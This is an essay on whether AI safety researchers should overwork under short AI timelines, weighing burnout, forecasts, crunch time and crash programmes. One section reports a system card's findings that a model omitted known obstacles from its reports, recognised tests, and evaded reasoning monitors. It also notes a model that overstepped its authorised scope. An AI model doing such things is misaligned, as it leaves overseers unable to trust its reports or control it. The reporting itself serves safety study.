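Rob Bensinger loved Salamon's essay but thought many people probably need to hear something closer to the opposite. In his view, these people ask too little of themselves, do whatever is pleasant, and treat themselves as fragile when they could do much harder things. He thought they don't have to sort out all their personal problems before taking on those things, and that good alignment work might not require them to give up a full life. He still agreed that effective altruists overextend themselves more often than they do too little.

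Salamon agreed that many people underestimate what they can do and too seldom try hard or frightening things. She added that they are often the same people who burn themselves out. Both can be true, because a researcher can work 60 hours a week on safe, familiar tasks and never attempt the difficult one. Asking more of that researcher might mean assigning a harder problem without adding hours. James Lucassen, another commenter, said that forcing himself to work too hard made him feel virtuous in the short run, even when staying up late would clearly spoil the next day.

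Sébastien Larivée saw no meaningful link between the hours people work and the number or quality of their insights, and gave the mathematician June Huh as an extreme example. But comparing people doesn't show whether one person would have more insights by working longer. A brilliant mathematician who works short days may have more ideas than a less able one who works long days, and either might have had more with an extra hour. A researcher needs to know what ten more hours of her own work would bring, and for work that depends on ideas, the evidence is consistent with anything from a modest gain to a loss. Larivée also said he was assuming that alignment mainly needs more insights. Much of the field's work is testing, replication and engineering, to which his claim doesn't apply.

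*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022), written by a student who was leaving Stanford to work on alignment, objected to the habit of rating people as a certain percentage of a researcher and telling those below a fixed bar to do something else. The student argued that people can improve, and that it is discouraging to belong to a community that constantly hints that they aren't good enough and never will be. The student suspected that this was a major cause of burnout.

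If people improve with time, Shlegeris's hiring bar seems a weaker reason for 60-hour weeks. Suppose the bar is 30% above what a newcomer gets done at 40 hours. She can reach it at once by overworking, or, if her output grows by 10% a year, in just under three years at 40 hours. Overworking therefore lets her start almost three years sooner, which matters a lot if the deadline is four years away and little if it is twenty.

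Commenters on the student's post disagreed about whether to discourage people. One recalled that a senior member of the community said at a 2015 workshop that the commenter was probably not smart enough for alignment, even though they had studied mathematics and computing for about two hours a day for nearly seven months. The senior member retracted the remark in 2017. But a former safety researcher wished they had given up sooner, and was happier in a relaxed, well-paid machine learning job. This commenter thought career advice in the field served the movement as well as the reader, which could easily hurt people. Another pointed out that medicine also filters people severely, because bad work does harm.

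Both experiences are credible, and each gives a reason to distrust the bar. If an experienced person can misjudge someone's ability after seven months, a newcomer shouldn't risk her health on such a judgment. For anyone who really is a bad fit, longer hours will only delay finding that out.

### Living with a short timeline

*My Model Of EA Burnout* argues that burnout in effective altruism usually comes from a long effort to serve the values a person thinks she should have while neglecting the ones she actually has, rather than from the hours she works. A commenter on the post added that people often burn out when they feel responsible for an outcome they have little power to change. Salamon's later *Ayn Rand’s model of “living money”; and an upside of burnout* offers what she calls a toy model, in which a person's conscious planning earns willpower by choosing things that nourish her in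 the long run. On that model, a plan that keeps drawing on her willpower without nourishing her will use it up.

None of these accounts rests on data, but if they are even partly right, a near deadline reduces what the field loses if a researcher burns out, because she has fewer useful years left. However, it also makes her more likely to burn out, because she feels more responsible and has no more power than before.

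An organiser at PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, has watched this happen among volunteers. Many grow frustrated with protests, which take a lot of cooperation and start small, and hope instead that a post or video will go viral. When the organiser defends a strategy that takes three to six years and brings some benefits along the way, they answer that this isn't taking the problem seriously. The organiser suspects that many repeat a three-year timeline as a mantra, telling themselves they need to hold out for only three years before they succeed or die. Some are so burnt out, the organiser warns, that they can end up seeing an upside to dying. The organiser wants campaigners to prepare for a long war and to live good lives while they fight it.

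Someone asked whether this meant no one should work on the shortest timelines. The organiser asked in reply whether such people were really working on them or only panicking, and added that if nothing could be expected to work within three years, people should stop trying and do things that take longer.

When AI safety researchers are unsure of their deadline, some of them should work on projects that would be useful within a year or two, but those researchers need not overwork. For example, a researcher working at a steady pace can write an emergency plan for a company in four months.

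In a 2025 essay, Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, describes a Fast World, in which AI transforms everything within a few years, and a Slow World, in which there is always more time. She thinks people who want to reduce AI risk should work in the Fast World but live in the Slow World. If they live in the Fast World, she warns, a friend's engagement or illness will matter less to them, and they may come to pity everyone who makes a ten-year plan. They may also spend money in ways they later regret, or overlook opportunities that take longer to produce results.

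She admits that living in the Slow World is a form of denial. Bensinger had objected to this kind of separation, in which people treat ordinary life and the arrival of AGI as unrelated subjects. He thought a parent who wants her child to have a long and happy life already has a reason to care about AI.

Salamon replied that around 2016 she badly wanted to have a child but decided to wait, because she expected AI soon and thought she could contribute. She considered the decision carefully, and people she consulted then and a few years later mostly thought it was working. In hindsight she believed the decision had led to a washed-out depression in which she found it hard to care about anything, including her work. Bensinger said this moved him towards her view. Her case suggests that people who put some things off for a deadline may never get another chance to do them.

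People may also find it hard to separate work from life, even when they try. According to *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, 68% of respondents to the survey that Spencer Greenberg discussed had difficulty switching off, which was the most common problem they reported.

### The premises that decide the dispute

The table shows how the deadline and the route combine, assuming that a researcher's work does more good than harm and that nobody equally good would take her place.

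| Time left | Known route | No known route |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months | A burst can pay if she finishes before she wears out | Pushing hard achieves little, but so does holding back |
| One or two years | Salamon would accept long hours on a decisive project | A burst pays only if she trusts her best guess or expects no better one in time |
| Five years or more | A steady pace usually gets more done | A steady pace gets more done and leaves her able to change direction |

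A near deadline alone doesn't justify burnout in any of these cases. In the right-hand column, it mostly makes both options worse. Salamon and Shlegeris disagreed largely about which box people were in, and a researcher in 2026 has to ask again which box her own project puts her in.

The table leaves out how well she can tell that she is failing. If she would notice within a month, she can try 60 hours in almost any of these situations and lose little. If she would notice only after burning out, even the top left-hand box is risky, because she can't judge how long she has before she wears out.

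### Who pays when an organisation declares an emergency

Shlegeris's argument is about a choice a person makes for herself. An organisation that calls its work an emergency makes part of that choice for other people, and it doesn't suffer the same harms.

Suppose an organisation's researchers usually move on after two years. If one of them spends those years in a burst, the organisation gets 2.6 years' worth of work instead of two. If she then leaves the field, the organisation loses nothing, because she would have moved on anyway. Her later employers lose the other eight years of work she might have done, and she alone bears the harm to her health. A manager who looks only at the organisation's own results would conclude that the burst was worthwhile, even if the field lost several times what it gained.

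Salamon noticed that organisations also benefit when their staff believe the work is decisive, because people who believe it work harder and stay loyal. Staff who want to be promoted have a reason to believe it too. She advised that when someone claims there is an emergency and asks for a particular sacrifice, people should treat the claim much as they would a request for money. She stressed that the claim may still be true. But people decide worse when rushed, so a researcher should want to understand the reasons for herself, especially when the person asking gains from her overtime.

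Newcomers are in the weakest position to refuse unsustainable work. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out that many people enter the field young, before they have learnt how hard they can work or how to set limits. The field encourages them to leave careers and move cities, and the post argues that this makes the field partly responsible for what happens to them afterwards. Someone who has just dropped out of university and moved into a house full of colleagues will find it much harder to refuse a 60-hour week than a senior researcher with savings and a reputation.

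In many cases burnout doesn't come from extra useful hours, so the organisation gets nothing in return. Pace attributed the cases he knew of to poor working conditions, with heavy expectations and little power, management or resources, or to empty promises of support and community. Salamon suspected that people sometimes make such promises half-deliberately to get work done, though she found this hard to check.

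A deadline far enough away to plan for cannot justify leaving in place conditions that cause burnout, such as unclear instructions. If a manager spends five hours a week giving clearer instructions to five people, and each of them wastes two fewer hours as a result, the team gains a net five hours in the first week.

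## How to judge whether the field has reached that point

Five things should be true before a researcher or a field starts a burst of unsustainable effort:

1. The deadline probably falls within the time the burst can last.
2. There is a list of specific work that would change the outcome.
3. Human hours limit how fast that work gets done, more than computing power, access to models or management does.
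4. The same hours will be worth much less later.
5. No cheaper remedy, such as hiring or delay, is available in time.

These five tests combine Salamon's conditions for accepting long hours, the break-even points for a burst and the evidence on how tired people work. No single source proposes them, and nobody has tried them on a past emergency. All five have to hold. Even with a near deadline, long hours don't help if people have no idea what to do before it, or if they have a list of urgent tasks but are waiting for a computer.

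| Test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Someone has fixed the date of a decision, or forecasters put nearly all the probability within the burst | Forecasters leave a substantial chance that the work will still matter years later |
| Specific work | People can name each task, the decision it would change and who will make that decision | The list contains problems but no tasks, or changes every few weeks |
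| Human hours | Finished experiments sit unread because nobody has time | People wait for computing time, a model or a manager's answer |
| Later value | The result is useless after a known date, and the same people have little else to do afterwards | The same people will be harder to replace next year |
| Remedies | The employer has tried to hire, postpone and drop tasks, and failed | Nobody has asked for more time |

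### How crunch time would begin

Ajeya Cotra, who was a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy and has since joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do, discussed crunch time in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025. She said it starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company. Progress that would otherwise have taken 10 to 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. She treats about 12 months as the default time between that point and AI that could easily take over the world, but she would much rather society took ten years or more.

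Cotra's plan for those months is to move as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to protecting people from it. AI systems would work on alignment, find and fix weaknesses in software, and help prepare for engineered diseases. The plan only works if the window lasts at least several months and the AI is good at something besides AI research. Cotra can imagine systems so specialised that they speed up the development of their successors but are useless for anything else.

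She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't redirect enough of their AI labour. A company might have AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people and assign only 100 of them to safety. On those figures, a safety researcher who persuaded the company to move another 0.3% of its AI workforce to safety would add as much labour as 1,000 human researchers could by working overtime and getting 30% more done.

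Some work has to start years earlier because neither AI nor overtime can speed it up much. Cotra's examples include stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, and making people familiar with ideas such as a US-China agreement to slow AI down. Governments need to remove the rules that make it hard for them to use AI. Funders need a way to approve a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour, since a process in which junior staff propose grants to their managers wasn't designed for that. When she spoke, over 80% of her employer's grant money went to salaries, and she thought most of that money might go to AI labour within a few years.

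Even in crunch time, some of the work would be limited by steps that have to happen one after another. Cotra says a hard theoretical problem may need three or four insights in a row, however many AI systems work on it. Diplomats would still have to meet. AI might also remain poor at work that doesn't provide quick feedback, such as running a large organisation for a year.

Outsiders could easily miss the start, because a company can use a model for months before releasing it. In the extracts host Rob Wiblin published with the episode, Cotra doubts that benchmarks alone will ever prompt anyone to give a warning, since researchers write a harder set of tests once models reach the top of the last one. She would rather know what share of a company's code changes AI mostly wrote and also mostly reviewed. The clearest signal would be a company's researchers making discoveries faster than before,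 but it would come late.

### How near the deadline is

In November 2026 METR reported something close to that signal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. People still controlled the research and mainly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

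Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report as a sign that time is running out. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI perhaps less than a year away, and notes that METR found no clear bottleneck. He also says the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could still appear, or the companies could stop.

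Research speed can double without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Ten years of ordinary progress will take 5.3 years if research stays 1.9 times as fast as it was, but about 2.6 years if the speed doubles again every year. One year's figures from one company aren't enough to tell which is happening.

OpenAI's figures show how much of the work still needs people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the rise. At 35% per task, an agent would complete a chain of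 five such tasks about once in 190 attempts, assuming no help, no retries and independent failures. Agents can often retry, so this is too pessimistic, but it shows that succeeding at tasks of a few hours is still far from running a research project.

There are other reasons to expect slower progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that the length of task models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly. METR's later finding about Anthropic is evidence against a slowdown, but it covers one company and uses a different measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per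 quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but also says that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

People should not rely on a company's own account of its risks, even a reassuring one. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. A later sign of concern is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it is the company's first public model to reach the level OpenAI calls High for AI self-improvement.

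Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive remain very spread out. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, collects several and adds his own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and belongs to the forecasting group AI Futures, gives a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, but the community's distribution is still very broad. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

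Even Kokotajlo's forecast, one of the shortest from a prominent forecaster, doesn't justify two years of work so intense that it ends a career. Ord reads the forecast as a 28% chance that AGI arrives before the US presidential term ends in January 2029, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after and 24% later. A researcher who starts at the end of 2026 and gets 30% more done for two years gains at most 0.6 years of ordinary work. If each later arrival falls in the middle of its term, and any arrival after 2037 counts as only eight years of lost work, she loses about 3.4 years on average. If her work has to be ready two years before AGI, she still loses about 2.0 years.

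METR's report came after that forecast, and Mowshowitz says it moved many people towards shorter timelines. But a burst can be mistimed on a short timeline too. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. If that system's arrival that month began crunch time as Cotra defines it, someone who started a two-year burst in November 2026 would leave eight months into crunch time.

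### Whether anyone knows what to do with the hours

Safety testing comes closest to having a list of specific tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In his review of the card, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

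A tester can turn each of these findings into a task. She can repeat the monitoring test on another company's model, or check whether a model reports obstacles more honestly when its instructions include a question about them. Someone at the company can then use the result to decide how much freedom to give the model.

The steps for fixing the problems are harder to list. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has no plan for dealing with models that evade its monitors. If that's right, more hours of testing will clarify the problem but won't solve it. Testing is still worth doing because it could lead a company to keep a model under tighter control, but the field doesn't know which steps would make the model safe.

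Longer lists of what needs doing mostly name subjects rather than specific tasks. Cotra and Wiblin, for example, discuss AI-assisted seizures of power, the premature fixing of society's values and the division of resources in space. A policy researcher could work steadily on any of these for ten years, but she couldn't plan a three-month burst until she knew which document she was writing and for whom.

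### What people are waiting for

Even specific tasks don't need overtime if the person doing them has to wait. For example, a test might need six days of computing and four days of human work, one after the other. If the researcher gets 30% more done in a day by working overtime, her part falls from four days to just over three, but the team finishes only about 10% faster. A team can find out where its time goes by writing down for two weeks what each person is waiting for.

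Outside researchers are often held back by a lack of access to the newest models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them when METR published its findings. An independent researcher who works 60 hours a week on older models still can't examine those three. Cotra worries that access could get worse in crunch time, because a company with a long lead might keep its best systems secret, and one that did sell access might charge more than a charity can pay.

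METR's investigation also gives a rough idea of how much individual effort adds to a company's progress. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models improved only 1.9 times as fast. If these figures are taken at face value, progress grew roughly as the 0.26th power of individual productivity, so 30% more output per person would speed up progress by about 7%.

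That figure deserves little trust, because people may overrate their own productivity, the newest model had been available for only part of the year, and safety work may depend on human effort more than model development does. But the gap is so large that managers should be wary of assuming that longer hours produce proportionally more progress.

Human hours do seem to limit how many results get read. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers find that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work, which people have to check closely before the company uses it at scale. More hours would help a tester who has access to a model and a pile of unread transcripts, but not a theorist who doesn't know what to try next.

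### How automated research changes the value of an hour

Automation can make later human work nearly worthless. Without help, agents at OpenAI already complete 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, though only 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Someone whose main skill is ordinary research engineering might reasonably decide to do as much as she can before agents take over that work.

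But a burst only makes sense for results that people need before agents can produce them. Suppose preparing a dataset takes 200 hours by hand today and will take ten hours of supervision in a year. A team that needs the data before then has to spend the 200 hours. A team that can wait would save 190 hours by doing so, and has no reason to work overtime on the data now.

Automation can also make human judgement scarcer. In October, each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, or about 40 per week, which was 11 times as much as in May. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, a researcher who went from 40 to 60 hours a week would add two and a half days to a total of 45, an increase of less than 6%. If agents' work has value only after a person has directed and checked it, her extra hours could add much more, but her mistakes could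 also do much more harm.

A reviewer who gets 100 results a week, ten of them wrong, might catch eight of the errors when rested but only six when tired, so she would miss twice as many. If the number of results grew elevenfold and she could somehow still check them all at the same rates, she would miss 44 errors a week when tired, compared with 22 when rested. These catch rates are invented, but the sleep research gives good reason to expect some gap between rested and tired reviewers.

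The evidence suggests that people still contribute most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, and one credited the assistant with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher interviewed had no confidence that this human advantage would last.

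Human judgement may therefore become more valuable for a while and then quickly lose that value. Suppose a steady researcher produces one unit of work each year, while a colleague produces 1.3 units in a one-year burst and 0.5 the year after. The burst is worthwhile only if work done next year is worth less than 60% as much as work done now. If it is worth 30% as much, the burst researcher's two years are worth 1.45 units and the steady researcher's 1.3. If crunch time makes next year's work worth three times as much, the totals are 2.8 for the burst researcher and 4 for the steady one.

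A research engineer may be on the first path if agents are about to take over her tasks. Someone who supervises agents or chooses which experiments to run is more likely to be on the second. So if ordinary research labour becomes much cheaper, the engineer has a reason to learn to supervise agents, which will be easier if she isn't exhausted.

### Whether a cheaper remedy is available

A short delay can help far more than overtime. A team with one month to test a model gets at most 45% more done by working 60-hour weeks. If the company waits two more months, the team has three times as long.

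Companies sometimes delay a release. In autumn 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. These delays followed security incidents and OpenAI's own concerns about a model, so they don't show that a tester could get two months just by asking. But they do mean that a safety team should ask for more time before it requires anyone to work through a weekend.

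An industry-wide slowdown is a less dependable remedy. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

Hiring can help with work that will last a year, but not with tests that must finish in three weeks. An organisation can sometimes pay for AI labour instead. In October, the average OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest use reached $23,000 a day. Few independent groups could match that without the kind of funding Cotra wants donors to prepare.

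### Planning when the dates are so uncertain

Ord advises planning for the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. He thinks governments and most other institutions do too little to prepare for it arriving soon. People who already work on AI safety may be going beyond a sensible hedge and betting on an early date, though he isn't sure, because nobody can see all the work the field is doing.

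A project with a late payoff can keep most of its expected value even if transformative AI might arrive first. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected from it. If someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it would still be the best about half the time after considering them.

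Ord points out that if AI transforms the world in 2035, the leading companies and the kind of AI system may differ from today's, and the US will have held two more presidential elections. Safety groups that build everything around today's companies and officials could find that their work no longer applies. They could also lose credibility if they had told everyone to expect AGI years earlier. Ord advises spending less time on daily AI news.

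A commenter on the essay agreed with much of it but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and argued that work for short timelines usually remains useful on long ones, while the reverse is less often true. This is a good reason to choose projects that could finish soon, but not to work at an unsustainable pace. Someone who burns out writing a safety test for 2027 may no longer be working in the field in 2035, even if the test is still useful.

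So the field can cover early and late dates by giving people different projects. If it hedged by overworking people instead, it would have fewer of them left for the later dates, which are likelier according to most of these forecasts. Ord stresses that none of this means people can slack off, and says the field doesn't know whether its race "is a sprint or a marathon".

### False alarms

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), by Valentine, proposes that people pause and rethink their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell if a price falls too far. Fear helps people escape immediate danger, but when the danger unfolds over decades, fear exhausts them without helping them escape.

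Valentine also suspects that some of the alarm comes from old emotional pain, which people express by describing the future in ever more frightening terms. Valentine offers no data for this and says it might be wrong, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. Anyone who starts a burst because she expects a deadline in 2028 has a reason to decide beforehand what she will do if 2028 is uneventful, because by then she will be tempted to move the date to 2030 and carry on.

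The first commenter to reply objected to the choice of 2028. Most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so about 80% of registered predictions implied a quiet 2028. Another commenter said that sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 seemed exactly the wrong policy. They proposed resting more today and sprinting harder as the end gets near, while keeping a small share of people sprinting at all times as a hedge. This proposal fits the arithmetic for a growing field, provided that someone can tell when the end is near.

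In reply to the first objection, Valentine said that almost everything they had heard was about AGI in the next few years. Another commenter thought this was predictable, because near dates attract more attention than their importance for strategy warrants. Organisations that benefit from a sense of emergency also have a reason to repeat them. A researcher who judges the deadline by how often people mention near dates will therefore tend to think it is closer than most forecasters do. She would do better to look at the forecasts themselves and at spending on data centres, whose growth several commenters expected to slow around 2027 to 2030 if AI hasn't transformed the economy by then.

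How much an alarm should raise someone's confidence in a near deadline depends on how reliable the alarm is. If an alarm sounds 90% of the time when the deadline is less than two years away and 20% of the time when it isn't, someone who starts with a 28% chance of a deadline that near should raise it to 64% when the alarm sounds, and someone who starts with 10% should raise it to 33%. In the earlier example of a deadline in either two years or ten, a career-ending burst was justified only with more than 92.5% confidence in the two-year deadline. To raise the first person's confidence that far, the alarm could sound no more than about 3% of the time when the deadline isn't near, and nothing in AI forecasting has a record that good.

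Shorter bursts lose less work, but the losses add up. A three-month burst followed by six months at half output loses a net 0.175 years of work, or about two months, if it turns out to be unnecessary. If a team responds this way to three false alarms and then to a real one, it loses 0.525 years to the false alarms and gains 0.075 during the real emergency. That extra work has to be worth seven times as much as ordinary work to make up for the false alarms.

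Some people would reject the search for a critical moment. On this view, AI safety is a permanent task for institutions, like fire safety, and its workload won't end with any particular model. One reply to Valentine said that preventing harmful technology would be no less important in 2028 than in any other year. The first commenter expected conditions to become more and more crunch-like without a sharp break. If the work has no final stage, people can't justify ruining their health by the rest they expect to get afterward.

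Much of the field's work does look like this. Companies release one model after another, and each needs tests, monitoring and people to investigate when something goes wrong. The view fits the worst risks less well. If AI took control from people, no institution could correct the mistake later, and work that could have prevented it would have had a deadline. Cotra's 12 months might also be too short for institutions to adapt at their usual speed. But the field can take both possibilities seriously by staffing itself for permanent work and applying the five tests separately to each piece of urgent work, without declaring a general emergency.

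### Who passes in late 2026

The table gives a judgement for the field and for five roles. "Yes" means that the condition for a burst holds.

| Role | Near deadline | Specific work | Human hours are the limit | Worth much less later | No cheaper remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field as a whole | No | In part | No | No | No |
| Tester before a fixed release date | Yes | Yes | If she has access | For that model | If the company refuses to wait |
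| Adviser before a vote on an AI law | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Often |
| Alignment researcher without a known route | Unlikely | No | Rarely | Unclear | No |
| Research manager | No | In part | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Person building stockpiles or institutions | No | Yes | Rarely | No | No |

Testers and policy advisers are the most likely to pass the test, and only for a few weeks at a time. A tester with three weeks' access to an unreleased model has a real deadline and can say what she would do with another 20 hours. But she fails the test if another model arrives the week after, because her later hours are then worth about as much as her current ones. This may be normal at an institute that tests every important release, and long hours there suggest that it has too few staff.

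The research manager's case is harder. Her time really is scarce, which makes her overtime valuable now and gives everyone around her a reason to ask for more. But she is also difficult to replace, and her judgement will probably become more valuable as AI agents produce more work for her team to assess, so her burnout would hurt the team's work for years.

The first answer could change for the whole field if outside investigators reported that AI was doing nearly all of a leading company's research, including choosing the experiments and reviewing the results. Cotra's default of 12 months would then become a reasonable planning assumption, and researchers with access and a list of tasks might be right to work at a pace they couldn't sustain. Those still waiting for access would do better to spend their first week getting it.

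## How a burst is prepared, limited and ended, and what can replace it

A tester who gets three weeks with an unreleased model can lose the first week to learning a new tool or finding out who can approve her report. In *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, Eli Tyre asked what researchers could do years ahead to avoid wasting such time. He assumed for the sake of argument that most alignment work will happen in the last few months or years before AGI, once researchers can study systems like the ones that matter. If so, the main job until then is to equip the people who will do that work.

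Before a burst, researchers should learn the fields they will need, such as machine learning and perhaps less obvious ones such as computer security or geopolitics. They should also work where developers will use their results. Tyre expected that by then new AI tools might arrive once a month or faster, and suggested having some people work full-time on turning them into working methods and teaching those to everyone else.

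He also wanted researchers to practise being as productive as they can by spending a week or a month each year doing whatever most helps their research, regardless of cost. Tyre thought he might benefit from paying someone to stay near him all day so he could talk through a problem as soon as he got stuck. That is too expensive in an ordinary year, but a trial would show whether it is worth paying for in crunch time. Such a period need not be a burst, because the most productive arrangement may involve shorter hours.

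Tyre suggested that researchers find the best amount of rest by binary search, comparing two schedules and repeatedly narrowing the range around the better one. He recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, thought his research went better after two days off.

This search is slow because research output varies from week to week. If a researcher's weekly output typically varies by 30% around its average, she needs about 140 weeks on each schedule to reliably detect a 10% difference between them. A 40% difference would take about nine weeks on each. Twenty colleagues who pool their results could detect the 10% difference in seven weeks on each schedule, if they can measure their output and the same schedule suits most of them.

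### Drills

In a reply to Tyre's post, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed fire drills, in which a team would pretend for a day or a week that something had happened. In his example, DeepMind has announced a system that passes the Turing test and will demonstrate it in a week, two journalists want interviews, and the team has to prepare for an emergency meeting that evening. He and others had discussed the idea at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, but the group never got round to trying it.

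He also suggested "snap drills", in which people try to reach their goals for the next two months in a single week. Nobody can do nearly nine weeks' work in one by working longer, since a 60-hour week adds at most about 45%. The team would have to drop most of its list and would learn which items it could do without, which is useful to know before a real emergency. People can learn this in a 40-hour week.

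Some preparation is administrative. In a reply to *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, Kokotajlo wanted an official list of AI safety problems that anyone could use to check a developer's explanation of why its system is safe. Another reply asked who would declare crunch time, in what situations, and whether there should be different levels of alarm. The commenter warned that if people haven't settled this beforehand, they could spend far too much of the available time arguing about whether to start.

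The right preparation depends on how long the emergency will last. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann divides emergencies into those lasting hours, months and years. For an emergency lasting hours, a team mainly needs a list of phone numbers and someone with the authority to decide. For one lasting months, it also needs relief staff. Hospitals faced this kind of emergency in the first months of COVID-19, without knowing when it would end. If an emergency lasts for years, people have to treat the work as their ordinary job and do it at a pace they can keep up.

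### What made crash programmes fast

People who defend a burst sometimes point to crash programmes, in which a government or company spends heavily to reach a goal quickly. The American effort to get COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 and the Apollo programme both reached difficult goals close to their deadlines.

| | COVID-19 vaccines | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A safe, effective vaccine and 300 million doses | Land a person on the Moon and bring him home |
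| Deadline | January 2021, set in May 2020 | The end of the 1960s, set in May 1961 |
| Earlier research | Decades of work on mRNA, and studies of related coronaviruses | Large rockets and engines, in development since the 1950s |
| Public money | More than $10 billion | About $25 billion |
| Parallel work | Several vaccines at once, with factories making doses before trials ended | Gemini flights practised docking while companies built the Apollo spacecraft |
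| End | First authorisation in December 2020, but far fewer doses than planned by the deadline | First landing in July 1969, last in December 1972 |

Many people in both programmes worked very long hours, but longer hours can explain only a small part of the speed. A new vaccine had commonly taken about ten years. If everyone had got 45% more done, ten years would have become almost seven. The first COVID-19 vaccines were ready within 11 months after the virus's genome was published.

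Most of the difference came from earlier research and from running steps in parallel. Scientists already knew which protein on the virus to target and how to hold it in a useful shape. Governments took on much of the financial risk, so companies could scale up production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Some steps stayed slow however hard people worked, because trial volunteers needed two doses several weeks apart, and then enough of them had to catch the virus.

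A commenter on *How do we prepare for final crunch time* mentioned BioNTech, which worked on cancer before it developed its COVID-19 vaccine. He thought large technology companies might likewise turn to alignment in a crisis. The comparison is a better argument for keeping skilled people and equipment available than for overworking anyone in the years before a crisis.

Apollo, which had about 400,000 people working on it at its peak, shows the danger of schedule pressure. In January 1967, a fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule and that none of them had called for the work to stop. NASA flew no astronauts for the next 20 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and it still met the deadline.

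These programmes are famous because they succeeded. The Soviet Union also tried to put people on the Moon, but its N1 rocket failed on all four launches. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. When the COVID-19 vaccines arrived 36 years later, there was still no approved HIV vaccine. HIV researchers had money and urgency, but they didn't know which kind of vaccine would work.

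Much of alignment research is closer to the HIV case. A crash programme could help the field run many tests in parallel or secure a company's computers, since people largely know how to do both. For the open problems, funding several competing approaches would probably help more than working longer hours on one approach.

### Limits on a burst

Before a burst starts, someone should write down its end date and the recovery time that follows. Suppose a team works three weeks at 130% of its normal output and then takes a week off. It gains four and a half working days during the burst and loses five during the week off. The team does slightly less work over the month, but more of it before the deadline, which is the only good reason for the burst. If a manager cancels the week off because the burst went well, the team keeps the extra four and a half days for now but starts the next project tired.

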